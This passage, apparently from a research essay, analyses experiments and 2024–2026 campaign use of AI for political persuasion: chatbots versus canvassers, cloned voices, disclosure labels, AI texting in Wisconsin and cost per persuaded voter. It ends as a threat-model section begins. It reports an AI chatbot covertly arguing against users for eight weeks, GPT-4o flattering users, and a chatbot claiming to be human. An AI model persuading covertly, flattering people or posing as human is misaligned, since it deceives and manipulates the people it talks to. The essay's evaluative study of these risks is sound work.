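Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that humans may do better by voice, on video or in person, where rapport could matter more, but argue that other large studies give little reason to expect a big difference. In one, political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text. In the listening trial, attentive listening made video conversations no more persuasive.

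This reply is only partly convincing. The study of video compared recorded messages, which can't pause for an answer or respond when someone looks away. The listening trial compared two kinds of video conversation, so both groups could see and hear the other person. Neither study measured the effect of moving a live conversation from the doorstep to a chat window. The phone trials support the researchers' position better, because phone volunteers did about three-quarters as well per conversation as canvassers. But people on those calls could still hear the volunteers and knew they were talking to a human.

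The experiments also didn't measure voting, and a donation made moments after a chat is at best a rough guide to turnout.

Some critics doubt the results because AI's superiority doesn't seem to have shown up outside experiments. Linch suspects that AI is still between an average person and an average professional at persuasion, and gives more weight to AI's apparently modest influence in the world than to contrived experiments. Tadepalli likewise argues that if campaigns had superhuman persuaders, their effects should be visible by now.

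These doubts are reasonable, but they partly concern a different question. Linch defines persuasion to include building relationships, attracting attention and moving mass audiences, and an AI could be poor at all of these and still outperform a canvasser in a 14-minute chat. AI could also be more persuasive than a canvasser without any visible effect, because hardly anyone chats with it about politics for that long without being paid. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, accepts the fundraising result as true "in an experimental setting" and thinks getting people's attention is harder.

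The experiments most closely resemble the work of campaign volunteers who answer replies to texts or write to people in online chats. The people they write to can't see or hear them, and they type as slowly as the debaters did. A campaign that replaced these volunteers with AI could expect to change more opinions per conversation, at least for a while. The experiments are much weaker evidence about replacing door-to-door canvassers, because they didn't test conversations at the door.

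## Synthetic voices, disclosure and repeated contact

People who type to a stranger in a survey window can't see or hear the stranger, may not know whether it is a person, and have no history with it. A campaign could try to make up for this by giving the AI a voice, letting people believe it is human, or offering them a chatbot that they use for weeks before it asks for anything.

### How human synthetic voices sound

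Most people can no longer reliably tell a synthetic voice from a human one. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Barrington and colleagues with voices cloned by a commercial system. Participants mistook a clone for the real speaker about 80% of the time. They correctly judged whether a voice was AI-generated about 60% of the time, not much better than chance.

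*Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) tested voices under conditions closer to a phone call. Participants heard 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls, some recorded by humans and some generated by AI, and did worse than chance at telling them apart. They listened for hesitations, pauses and changes of tone, all of which current software can imitate, and often mistook the human recordings for AI. Someone reading a scam script aloud may sound stilted, so the below-chance score may partly reflect these particular clips.

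Imitating a specific person seems harder. In *VIPBench* (2026), a test of how people recognize voices, 1,290 listeners judged whether two clips came from the same speaker. They said yes 59% of the time when the clips were a clone and its source, and 26% of the time when they were real recordings of two different people. The clones in Barrington's experiment did better, perhaps because they were made with different software. A turnout campaign needs this kind of match only if it wants to impersonate a politician or a voter's friend.

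All these listeners heard recordings. In a live call, a long delay or an answer that misses the point could also reveal that the caller is software. Still, 97% of customers in the Chinese loan trial did not notice they were talking to a bot, even though it could only follow a tight script.

### Persuasion by voice

A human-sounding voice is useful to a campaign only if people listen and respond. In *The Sound of Persuasion*, a study led by the political scientist Ethan Busby, about 4,300 American adults spoke with AI by phone. The team recruited them through a survey company in May and June 2025 (Dolan, 2026, *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more*). Participants first gave their views on government spending on defense and on aid to the poor. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant one of the two topics and a caller with a male or female voice.

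The calls lasted two or three minutes, according to *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), an account of the study in the Russian newspaper Век. GPT-4o asked what the person thought and then argued for the opposite view in one of 14 synthetic voices. On average, people moved toward the AI's position, and more so on defense than on aid to the poor. Male and female voices were about equally persuasive overall. Female voices did somewhat worse when arguing for positions people associate with men, but that result comes from an exploratory analysis and needs another test.

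The researchers told everyone before the call that they would be dealing with AI, but the caller did not repeat this. People can therefore change their minds after talking to a voice they know is artificial. But these people had agreed to take part, and all of them talked to AI, so the trial can't show whether a human caller would have done better.

Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, studied longer conversations. They recruited 616 people in Britain and asked them whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough, on a scale from 0 to 10. Most then talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes, and either side could interrupt. The control group only recorded a short statement of their own views. The researchers told the AI to hold one of the two positions or neither, but did not tell it to persuade anyone.

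| The AI's instructions | Change in opinion, compared with the control group | Conversations in which the AI gave evidence | Conversations in which it addressed the person's own reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold that feminism has not gone far enough | 0.96 toward "not far enough" | 98% | 85% |
| Hold that feminism has gone too far | 0.38 toward "too far" | 88% | 52% |
| Take no position | 0.37 toward "not far enough" | 73% | 74% |

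GPT-4o argued one side much better than the other. When it had to argue that feminism had gone too far, it hedged or changed the subject three-quarters of the time instead of addressing the reasons of people who disagreed. Frantzi and colleagues suspect that the model leans toward the opposite view, though they acknowledge that there may be fewer good arguments for "too far". A campaign can't assume that a voice agent will be equally persuasive for any cause.

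The AI also flattered people or avoided challenging them in about nine in ten conversations. People found those conversations more persuasive, but their opinions changed no more than other people's. Nobody randomized this behavior, so the finding is only a correlation. Similarly, human canvassers were no more persuasive when they listened attentively.

Neither study included a typed version of the same conversation, and Frantzi and colleagues call the evidence comparing voice agents with text agents or humans sparse. The *Science* study also used GPT-4o, which allows a rough comparison. Its typed chats moved opinions by about 9 points out of 100. The two spoken conversations with assigned positions moved them by an average of 0.67 points out of 10, or about 7 out of 100, without any instruction to persuade. The topics differed, so a gap of 2 points means little, but the comparison gives no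 sign that a voice makes AI much more persuasive.

The spoken conversations with AI still changed opinions, even though speech limits how much an AI can say. They contained about 1,300 words from both sides together, while AI alone wrote about 2,000 in the typed matches against debaters and canvassers.

Adding a face probably doesn't change much, at least in recorded messages. Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues found in 2021 that political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), Chen, Kalla and colleagues compared a typed chatbot with a three-minute video of a teacher. Both argued that undocumented immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. The teacher described excellent students who could not afford college, and the researchers chose this video because it had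 worked unusually well before.

The chatbot raised support for immigrants' access to benefits by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and the video raised it by 0.35. Five weeks later the effects were 0.21 and 0.20. Seeing and hearing a sympathetic human thus had about the same effect as a short typed exchange with the chatbot. But a recording can't answer questions, and viewers have no reason to care what the teacher in it thinks of them. A live visitor's face might matter more, but no experiment here compared a live visitor with AI.

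### AI voices in the 2024 campaigns

Campaigns and tricksters began using synthetic voices before most of this research appeared. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received a recorded call that imitated President Biden's voice and urged them not to vote in the primary (Sifry, 2024, *How AI Is Transforming the Way Political Campaigns Work*). The Federal Communications Commission later fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025.

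In India's general election that spring, campaigns phoned voters using clones of politicians' voices, often with the politicians' approval. The technology was similar to that used in New Hampshire, but the purpose was ordinary campaigning.

There appears to be no published estimate of how either set of calls affected turnout. Comparing people who got a call with people who didn't would be subject to selection bias unless the caller had left out a random group. The effect could also be too small to detect without a very large trial. Earlier recorded calls raised turnout by about 0.11 percentage points among people assigned to receive them. If cloned voices do as well, detecting the effect would take about 6.5 million people when turnout is near 50%. A national campaign in India could run a trial that large, but New Hampshire has too few people.

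The best available comparison is Governor Perry's genuine recorded call in Texas, which had no significant effect. A perfect imitation of a popular politician should do no better than the politician. But Perry asked for support, whereas the fake Biden call discouraged people from voting. A lie about whether or when to vote might work even where an endorsement doesn't, and the Texas trial can't rule that out.

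American campaigns were also starting to try AI callers that could answer questions, unlike Perry's call and the fake Biden's. Sifry describes Ashley, a voice agent that spoke more than 20 languages, built by the start-up Civox for Shamaine Daniels, a candidate for Congress in Pennsylvania. A competing product, VotivateAI, sounded more human and could work from a general description of the campaign instead of a precise script. In December 2023, the head of Civox expected to be making tens of thousands of calls a day by the end of that month, and soon over 100,000.

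These predictions were about how many calls the software could make. Sifry's article has no data on how many people stayed on the line or whether any of them voted as a result. Sifry worried that voters already tired of campaign calls and texts might recoil.

### What a label changes

Voters' tendency to recoil may depend on whether they know they are dealing with software. When people only read a message, this knowledge seems to make little difference to their opinions. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed Americans messages about public policies. Some people saw a label attributing the message to AI, some saw one naming a human expert as the source, and others saw no label. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, reports that the sample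 was just over 1,500 people and that one of the policies was letting colleges pay student athletes.

The messages moved opinions by 9.7 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, even though 94.6% of those who saw a label believed it. With about 500 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a difference of 2 or 3 points, but it would have shown if the labels had removed most of the effect.

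Chen and colleagues found the same in conversation. Their chatbot told some of the 5,198 participants that it was human and others that it was an AI. The two versions differed in persuasion by 0.00 points on the five-point scale (standard error 0.033). Claiming to be human could therefore have added at most about 0.065 points, less than a fifth of the chatbot's 0.36-point effect. After five weeks the difference was still close to zero, at 0.018 points, but this estimate was less precise relative to the effect that remained.

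This result is weaker than it looks if participants didn't believe the chatbot was human. Someone who meets a fast, articulate conversation partner in an online survey may well assume it is software. If most people in both groups thought so, their opinions would have changed equally even if knowing the truth mattered a great deal. The labels in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues don't have this problem, but they were on written messages, and people expect less from a written message than from a conversation partner.

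Some earlier studies found that people rate messages lower when they are labeled as AI-written. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of this research, cites an experiment in which people judged arguments significantly less persuasive when a label said AI had written them. In another, people liked vaccine messages less if they thought the messages came from AI rather than a health authority. But these studies asked people what they thought of the messages, and Chen and colleagues point out that such ratings rarely predict how much a message changes people's minds.

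In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), 1,800 people in the United States and Britain judged imaginary contacts from campaigns, in which either a human campaigner or an AI chatbot got in touch about an issue they cared about. People judged the outreach more harshly if it came from AI, and also if it was trying to change their minds. This dislike could reduce goodwill toward a campaign's candidate even when the campaign persuades people on an issue, and an experiment that measures only policy views would not detect that loss.

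The label experiments seem hard to reconcile with the Chinese sales calls, where purchases fell by about 80% when the bot said it was a bot. One difference is that the customers could hang up, and more than half did, while participants in a paid survey have a reason to keep reading or typing.

Suppose 1,000 people answer a campaign's call and a full conversation changes 4% of their votes. If everyone stays on the line, the campaign gains 40 votes. If 56% hang up when the caller says it is an AI, as in the loan trial, 440 people remain and the campaign gains about 18 votes. Disclosure has then eliminated more than half the gain, even though the arguments are just as persuasive. An experiment that studied only completed conversations would find that disclosure had no effect.

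Even the customers who stayed on the line bought much less, so hang-ups can't account for the whole drop in sales. The disclosure must have changed how these customers responded to the offer.

The most likely reason is that buying requires more trust than changing one's opinion. Readers can judge an argument about college tuition on its merits, whether a person or a machine made it, but a borrower has to trust that the offer is real and that the caller has understood the request. The truck drivers only had to say they were interested in hearing more, and they expressed about as much interest after the disclosure as without it. Consumers in 2019 were also less used to AI than participants in 2025, which may explain some of the difference.

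Voting doesn't require trusting the caller with money, so disclosure may hurt a turnout call less than a loan offer. But a voter might still feel less obliged to a machine, so a label could remove most of the social pressure to vote even if the arguments stay just as persuasive. The label experiments didn't test this, because they measured opinions and, at most, intentions to share a message.

Disclosure could even help in some conversations. Tomaino found that people argued back less when they thought they were talking to AI, and attributes this to a belief that AI can't be persuaded. Many participants in the pilot studies saw little point in arguing because they thought a chatbot had no real opinions, or had a position that somebody had programmed into it. But the conversations were about questions like whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, and people may be more likely to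 argue back about abortion or a presidential candidate.

Disclosing an AI's purpose reduces its persuasiveness more than disclosing that it is an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that chatbots were less persuasive when people knew the chatbots were meant to persuade them. In one version, a card shown before the chat disclosed this aim and reproduced the chatbot's instructions word for word. The test covered 60 British policy positions, chosen mostly because AI had argued them effectively in the *Science* study, so there was a large persuasive effect to reduce. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) likewise found that a short warning before the chat gave people some protection.

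Such warnings weaken persuasion but don't prevent it. In the American, Canadian and Polish election experiments, people knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, and many still moved toward its candidate.

### Weeks with the same chatbot

Texts from friends seem to raise turnout much more than texts from strangers. A chatbot that someone talks to every day is no longer quite a stranger, so it might gain some of a friend's influence and could use that influence without the person noticing.

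*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested the second possibility in a preregistered field experiment. The experiment randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third did too, but then had one conversation that openly tried to persuade them.

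| Type of persuasion | Effect (standard deviations) | Effect on a yes-or-no policy question (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 1 |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 |

The covert effect is so small that it may be zero, and the experiment clearly rules out a covert effect close to that of the open conversation. If the three groups were about equal in size, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.04 standard deviations between two of them, though adjusting for people's earlier opinions would reduce that difference.

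The most likely explanation is that the chatbot had few opportunities to persuade. It could argue only when a user brought up the right subject, and people mostly use chatbots for other things. If only one user in ten ever brought it up, an average effect of 1 point across all users would mean an effect of 10 points among those who did. So the chatbot may have been reasonably persuasive when the subject came up. Steering conversations to the subject more often would have created more opportunities, but users might have noticed or stopped using the chatbot.

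The comparison also favors the open conversation because it took place after the eight weeks, so its effect had less time to fade than the effect of arguments made in the first week. In the *Science* study, GPT-4o's effect on opinions shrank by about 60% within a month, and the effect of the chatbot that Chen and colleagues tested shrank by about 43% within five weeks. Fading might explain part of the 20-point gap, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, since the covert chatbot could keep arguing until the eight weeks ended.

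Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger from AI persuasion, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. This is a fair criticism of applying survey results to everyday chatbot use. It applies less to a campaign that starts the conversation by phone or text, though people can ignore those calls and texts too.

The experiment also doesn't establish whether people are more influenced by a chatbot they know. That would require comparing an open appeal from a chatbot someone has used for weeks with the same appeal from a new one. In the *Science* study, chats with an unfamiliar AI moved people who disagreed with it by 15.2 points out of 100, which is at least 0.3 standard deviations. The open conversation in the newer experiment, also aimed against people's existing views, had an effect of 0.36 standard deviations.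 Eight weeks with a chatbot therefore don't seem to have made people much easier to persuade, although the models and topics differed.

Daily use can change how people feel about AI. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports a trial in which people talked with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers assigned them to use text or voice and to discuss personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked. Afterward, participants said whether they would choose AI, and whether they would choose a human, in situations where they might want support. The month of chats shifted these preferences even among people who had not chosen to use AI for support.

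That is a kind of influence, but the trial did not measure political opinions or voting, and preferring to discuss one's problems with a chatbot is very different from voting as it suggests. People who choose an AI companion and feel attached to it may respond more strongly than people required to talk to ChatGPT for a study.

The Resistbot trial remains the closest evidence on turnout, but it can't show how much of the gain came from users already knowing the chatbot. A friend who texts someone about an election may also ask about it in person the following week. A chatbot could follow up too, but its user can ignore it without disappointing anyone.

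## AI texting in the 2026 campaigns and the problem of reach

Most of the chatbots tested in experiments so far talked with people whom researchers had recruited and often paid, but a campaign has to find its own audience. American campaigns began using conversational AI on a large scale in 2026, mostly by text message. Judging by early figures, very few of the people they text ever have a conversation with the AI.

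### How the texting works

Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, says in an NPR report by Javaid (2026), *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, that a human writes and sends the first text in almost all cases, and AI takes over only if the recipient replies. According to Watson (2026), in *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, the software is usually a language model that the campaign has given approved material and instructions for engaging voters. It can hold thousands of conversations in a day and records what voters say they care about, so a campaign may find it useful even if it changes no votes.

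Convos, one of the companies selling this service, advises campaigns to keep the opening text to a sentence, an introduction and a question. Its chief executive, Tom Carroll, told Javaid that the software replies within 30 seconds, in any language, and is like "the greatest volunteer you've ever had." Convos worked on 10 campaigns in 2025 and hoped to work on more than 100 in 2026. By July it had reached about half that number. Nobody knows how many campaigns use such software, partly because, according to vendors, their clients would rather not talk about it.

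North Dakota and California require campaigns to say in the first message that the recipient is dealing with a virtual assistant. Convos encourages its clients to disclose this everywhere. Its co-founder Andrew Missey says in Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* that some people reply more readily and talk longer when they know it's AI. Missey calls this evidence anecdotal, and he has a product to sell. It could still be true of people who just want a quick answer. But a company that looks only at its conversations can't tell how many people didn't reply because of the disclosure.

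The law is one reason to text instead of call. After the fake Biden call in New Hampshire, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that existing limits on artificial voices apply to AI, so a campaign generally needs people's consent before a voice agent can call their cell phones. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) describes the ruling more broadly, as making AI-generated voice calls illegal.

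### The Wisconsin count

The best-documented program took place before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026. Defend Our Courts, a group supporting the liberal candidate Chris Taylor, worked with Convos to text voters it had identified as undecided. One message introduced the sender as "a virtual assistant standing by to answer your questions" before the vote on Tuesday. Taylor won easily, but there was no control group, so her win doesn't show whether the texts had any effect.

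According to the most detailed count, the program texted 1,172,587 people and had 21,316 conversations, at a cost of about $84,000. Only the organizers could have counted the conversations, so these figures are effectively self-reported. Press figures are lower. Defend Our Courts told Wisconsin Public Radio that over 10,000 people had responded, and Deseret News reported more than 10,000 conversations in less than three weeks.

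Both counts could be true, because 21,316 is more than 10,000, but a group with 21,316 conversations to advertise would be unlikely to round down that far. The lower figure may date from before the last days of the campaign, or it may leave out people who sent only a word or two. The table shows how much depends on which count is right. Its last row uses the 0.25-point average gain from plain texts in the 2018 midterm, reported by Northeastern Global News.

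| | Detailed count | Press reports |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 21,316 | 10,000 |
| Share of people texted | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| Cost per conversation | $3.94 | $8.40 |
| Turnout gain each conversation would need to match a plain text | 14 points | 29 points |

Figures from another vendor, Vector Political, show how loosely companies use the word "conversation." Marty Santalucia, a partner there, told Javaid that the company had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about 1 for every 100 texts. But he also said that 5% to 10% of people respond, which would be at least 125,000 people if each text had gone to a different person.

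The most likely explanation is that Vector counts only longer exchanges as conversations. Santalucia said that 10% to 20% of those who respond go on to exchange ten or more texts, or 0.5% to 2% of everyone texted. The reported conversation rate falls within that range. If so, many more people reply than converse, and a reply can be as short as "stop" or "who is this?" The 2.5 million may also include several texts to the same person, in which case the rates per person are higher.

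### What the conversations could add

The effect per person texted is the conversation rate times the effect of a conversation. Nobody has measured how such a conversation affects turnout, so the table applies two assumed effects to the Wisconsin program. A gain of 4 points would match a good canvasser. A gain of 20 points would match the largest effect on petition signing that Hackenburg and colleagues found in paid surveys, and would be astonishing for voting. For comparison, the table also shows what plain texts to the same people would achieve, assuming the 2018 average and the same cost of about 7 cents per person.

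| | Effect per person texted (points) | Extra votes | Cost per extra vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations, if each adds 4 points | 0.07 | 850 | $99 |
| Conversations, if each adds 20 points | 0.36 | 4,260 | $20 |
| Plain texts | 0.25 | 2,930 | $29 |

If the software's conversations are as effective as a canvasser's, they gain less than a third as many votes as an ordinary mass text. They would have to be more than three times as effective as a canvasser's to gain more votes than the text.

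This calculation leaves out the opening text, which could easily have a larger effect than the conversations. Everyone in the program got that text, including the 98% who never had a conversation. If it worked as well as an average plain text, the whole program would raise turnout by 0.32 points, and the AI conversations would account for less than a quarter of the gain. A campaign therefore has to decide whether adding AI conversations to its texts is worth the extra money.

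The opening text may also be a worse reminder because its main purpose is to start a conversation. In Dale and Strauss's trial, adding a hotline number made a text less effective. However, the Wisconsin message did mention when the election was.

Who replies also matters. If most of the people who reply follow politics and always vote, a conversation can't raise their turnout much. The large texting program of 2018 had no effect on people who were already likely to vote.

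Defend Our Courts was mainly trying to persuade people, though, and Wisconsin was a good place to try it. The ballot in its Supreme Court elections doesn't show the candidates' parties, and the group's co-founder said most residents were still unsure whom to support less than two months before the election. If one conversation in ten won over a voter who would otherwise have chosen the other candidate, which is a generous assumption, the texts would have gained about 2,100 votes, or 0.18% of the people texted. Each of those votes would also have been lost by the other candidate, so the margin would have moved by about 4,300. That could decide a very close race, but it would not have changed the result of this one.

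### Doors, phones and texts

A conversation rate of 1.8% is far below what older methods have achieved. The table compares it with figures from earlier trials. The canvassing cost covers only wages, based on the $20 an hour that Gerber and Green paid and the ten conversations an hour they assumed. The phone cost per conversation is derived from Ha and Karlan's cost per vote.

| Method | Share of list reached | Cost per conversation |
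|---|---|---|
| Canvassing | 25% to 30% | $2 (1998 wages) |
| Paid calls with an interactive script | 33% | $0.60 (2004) |
| AI texting in Wisconsin | 1.8% | $3.94 (2026) |

The AI conversations were surprisingly expensive. Prices have roughly doubled since 1998, so a conversation with a canvasser would cost about $4 today if canvassers still spoke with ten people an hour. They probably speak with fewer now, but even a canvasser who earns $40 an hour and speaks with five people in that time costs $8 per conversation, only twice the cost of an AI conversation in Wisconsin.

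AI has made conversations very cheap, but campaigns still have to pay to find people who will talk. In a study discussed below, running the model cost about 5 cents per conversation. At that price, all 21,316 conversations in Wisconsin would have cost about $1,100, or just over 1% of the $84,000. Nearly all the rest must have gone on the vendor's charges and on sending messages, most of which nobody answered.

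Human campaigners can also hold this many conversations. The Working Families Party's *WFP Memo* (2025) reports that the party's volunteers and staff had more than 25,605 one-on-one conversations at doors and by phone before Wisconsin's 2025 Supreme Court election, about 4,000 more than the AI had a year later. The party counted 661,330 contact attempts, or about 26 for every conversation, although that total may include mailings such as its 36,868 postcards. These figures, too, are self-reported.

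AI saves labor. At ten conversations an hour, 21,316 conversations would take more than 2,100 hours of canvassing, and a small group may not have enough people to do that. Expanding further is harder, because Defend Our Courts had already texted over a million people in a state of about six million. It couldn't have had ten times as many conversations by sending ten times as many texts.

Reaching people is probably getting harder by every method. Josh Justice, who runs the texting company Peerly, told Javaid that phone banks declined as landlines disappeared and that people have grown suspicious of strangers at the door. Justice sells an alternative to both, but the decline in contact rates is well known. Many cell phones can now ask unknown callers to state their business before the owner picks up. No trial seems to have measured how much this screening reduces campaigns' contact rates.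 Calls from human volunteers add 2.3 points in a midterm or presidential election, so an equally good voice agent would need a contact rate of about 11% to match a plain text.

Apple and other companies have introduced features that can move text solicitations out of the main inbox, according to Campaigns & Elections. Voters also ignore some texts because they get too many. One Ohio voter told Javaid about getting as many as five political texts a day, with no way to tell who had sent them. Jessica Alter, whose nonprofit Tech for Campaigns helps Democrats with digital marketing, thinks there are better uses for AI than rescuing a channel people already hate. If every campaign starts sending conversational texts, reply rates may fall below the one in Wisconsin.

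### Receiving a message and accepting it

Chen and colleagues, whose chatbot argued for lower college tuition for undocumented immigrants, built their whole study around this problem. They took their framework from the political scientist John Zaller, who divided persuasion into two steps: a person must first receive a message and can then accept or reject it. Most experiments on AI measure only the second step. A campaign has to pay for the first one too, so what matters to it is

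cost per persuaded voter = cost of exposing one person ÷ effect on a person exposed.

Chen and colleagues estimated the effect from the follow-up survey in their first experiment. The chatbot and the video of a teacher had each raised support for the tuition policy by about 13 percentage points at first, and about 5 points of that remained after five weeks. A second experiment, with 5,267 people, compared a chatbot with real campaign ads of 30 to 60 seconds on immigration, transgender people's use of restrooms and the minimum wage. The chatbot again did no better than the videos.

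They then measured what it costs to get someone to talk to a chatbot. An ad on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat cost $199.74 and produced 55 conversations. A second ad offered $1 for chatting and produced 102 conversations for $264, including gift cards. They also recruited people through Prolific. For the cost of advertising, they used the price of YouTube ads that viewers can't skip, about $50 per 1,000 views.

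| Route | Cost per person exposed | Assumed effect (points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, through an ordinary Meta ad | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, through a Meta ad offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |
| YouTube ad | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |

The 2026 version in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* reaches the same conclusion. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) gives that version's estimates as $48 to $75 for chatbots and $100 for traditional methods. The first experiment has 5,150 participants in the journal version and 5,198 in the preprint.

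The Wisconsin program fits these figures well. A conversation there cost $3.94, slightly more than one through an ordinary Meta ad. If the effect were 5 points, each persuaded voter would cost about $79.

### Where the $100 comes from

The chatbots look cheaper than ads mainly because Chen and colleagues assumed that an ad keeps only 1% of its measured effect outside a survey, while a chatbot keeps all of it. Survey participants have to watch an ad and know they should pay attention, so the same ad surely does less in ordinary life. The team asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the effect would remain. The median answer was 14%, and the answers ranged from 1% to 60%. The team used the lowest answer, arguing that real campaigns have very small effects and that experts tend to overestimate them.

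The next table recalculates the cost per persuaded voter with other discounts.

| Share of the survey effect that survives | YouTube ad | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1 | $48 to $74 |
| 60% (highest expert answer) | $1.70 | $80 to $120 |
| 14% (median answer) | $7 | $340 to $530 |
| 1% (lowest answer) | $100 | $4,800 to $7,400 |

The published comparison uses the ad figure from the bottom row and the chatbot figures from the top row. Ads become cheaper than any chatbot route once slightly more than 2% of the ads' effect survives. If the median expert is right about ads, they cost $7 per persuaded voter, and a chatbot can't match that even if its effect isn't discounted.

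The cost per persuaded voter also depends on the price of ads. By Google's own figures, a thousand views cost $2.70 to $8.10. The $50 figure came from political practitioners who had bought ads during the 2024 election, when demand was high. At Google's prices, even an ad that kept only 1% of its effect would cost $5 to $16 per persuaded voter.

A smaller discount for chatbots than for ads is reasonable, because someone waiting for a video to start can look away from the ad, while a person typing replies to a chatbot is attending to it. But applying no discount at all would be too generous. Chen and colleagues read the transcripts and found that Prolific participants were more persuadable, or more willing to engage, than people who came through Meta. They also counted anyone who typed a single statement as a full conversation. Only 73 of the 102 people attracted by the $1 offer typed a second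 statement, and counting only those 73 raises the cost per persuaded voter from $53 to about $73.

It makes sense for a study of how dangerous chatbots might be to err in their favor, because underestimating a threat is worse than overestimating it. Nearly every assumption favored the chatbots, and they came out only a quarter to a half cheaper than ads. That result is best read as an upper limit on their advantage, so a campaign should not use the same numbers to decide how to spend its money.

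"Persuaded voter" is also a loose term here, since the 5 points refer to support for a tuition policy. Votes are much harder to change. In the last two months of an American general election, personal contact changes about 0.6% of them. A chatbot with that effect would cost about $400 to $610 per vote, though ads would presumably also do worse.

Their argument also depends on how many people each method can reach. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so talking to every one of them would persuade about 5,500 people. On Meta, 8,253 people saw the ad offering $1, and fewer than 1% of them typed two statements. Showing that ad to 130 million adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and persuade about 57,000 voters. By comparison, a month of YouTube ads could reach 42 million people and persuade 21,000.

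Chen and colleagues conclude that advertising is easier to scale, but these figures hardly support that. The effect is 0.044 points per person who sees the Meta ad and 0.05 per person who sees the YouTube ad, which is practically a tie. Advertising has a clear lead only if it keeps more than 1% of its survey effect, and at most 11 of the 12 experts may have estimated that it would. At the experts' median estimate, the YouTube campaign would persuade about 290,000 people.

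### Better models and the same bottleneck

Newer models are more persuasive than the ones in that study. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on 19,145 people. In the first of two experiments, in August 2025, chatbots raised support for the tuition policy by 20.3 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for a short video of a human advocate. All four models in that experiment had larger effects than the video, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had the largest, at 22.4 points.

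On the minimum wage, the chatbots' lead was larger, at 13.6 points to 5.9, but this comparison is weaker because a technical fault replaced the human video with a blank page. The researchers instead used an estimate from the earlier study, adjusted for differences between the two samples. The second experiment, in November 2025, tested newer models without a human comparison.

Part of the improvement may come from longer messages. The chatbots in the 2025 study typically wrote 258 to 281 words per conversation, while those in the August experiment wrote 614. Length and speed explained most of AI's lead over debaters, so they could matter here too, though nobody randomized length in these experiments. Instructing the models to rely on information worked best in the *Science* study but did not help overall here. It slightly helped some models in the August experiment but cut GPT-4.1's effect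 from 17.1 points to 12.7. A campaign therefore can't assume instructions that work for one model will work for another.

Chen, Kalla and Le conclude that the gains in persuasiveness could threaten democratic societies. But a better model only makes the chats more persuasive; it doesn't get more people to reply. If the lasting effect of a chat grew by half, in line with the immigration result, the cost per persuaded voter would fall from $48–$74 to about $32–$49. The experiment measured opinions only right after the chat, however, so it doesn't show whether the lasting effect grew. In Wisconsin, making the conversation 50% more effective would raise the effect per person texted from 0.07 to 0.11 points, a smaller gain than getting twice as many people to reply.

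Campaigns could avoid paying for attention if voters started the conversations themselves. A study for Orchestra, a Democratic-aligned public relations firm, estimates that chatbots get 650,000 questions about politics every week, according to NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems*. At that rate, chatbots get as many political questions in under six hours as the Wisconsin program had conversations. But campaigns don't control these chatbots. They can try to influence the material the chatbots draw on, but they can't tell the chatbots to argue for their candidates or ask anyone to vote.

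### The missing turnout trial

As of early December 2026, no published randomized trial appears to have tested whether texts or calls from a language model raise turnout. The closest is still the Resistbot trial, which used a simpler chatbot. Someone may have run a trial around the November 3 midterms, but the results would probably not be out yet because states take time to update their voter files.

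If such a trial compared people who got a conversational text with people who got a plain one, it would need about 15 million people to detect a difference of 0.07 points when turnout is near 50%. It would be much easier to randomize only the people who reply, giving half the AI conversation and half a polite standard answer with a link. Detecting a 4-point effect would then take only about 4,900 people who reply. The Wisconsin program had more than four times that many conversations, enough to detect an effect of about 2 points.

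## What this implies for threat models of mass AI persuasion

*Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) cites a survey in which 79% of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about large-scale manipulation of public opinion. That concern could refer to a stolen election, a wave of phone scams or a few badly advised ministers, and causing each of these would require different things. A threat model specifies who could cause a harm, by what steps, and what each step requires.

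### What a persuader needs

Someone who wants to use AI to persuade people on a mass scale needs five things:

1. Access: a way to contact the right people.
2. A conversation: enough of those people have to respond and keep talking.
3. An effect: the conversation has to change what they think or do.
4. Persistence: the effect has to last until they vote, pay or decide.
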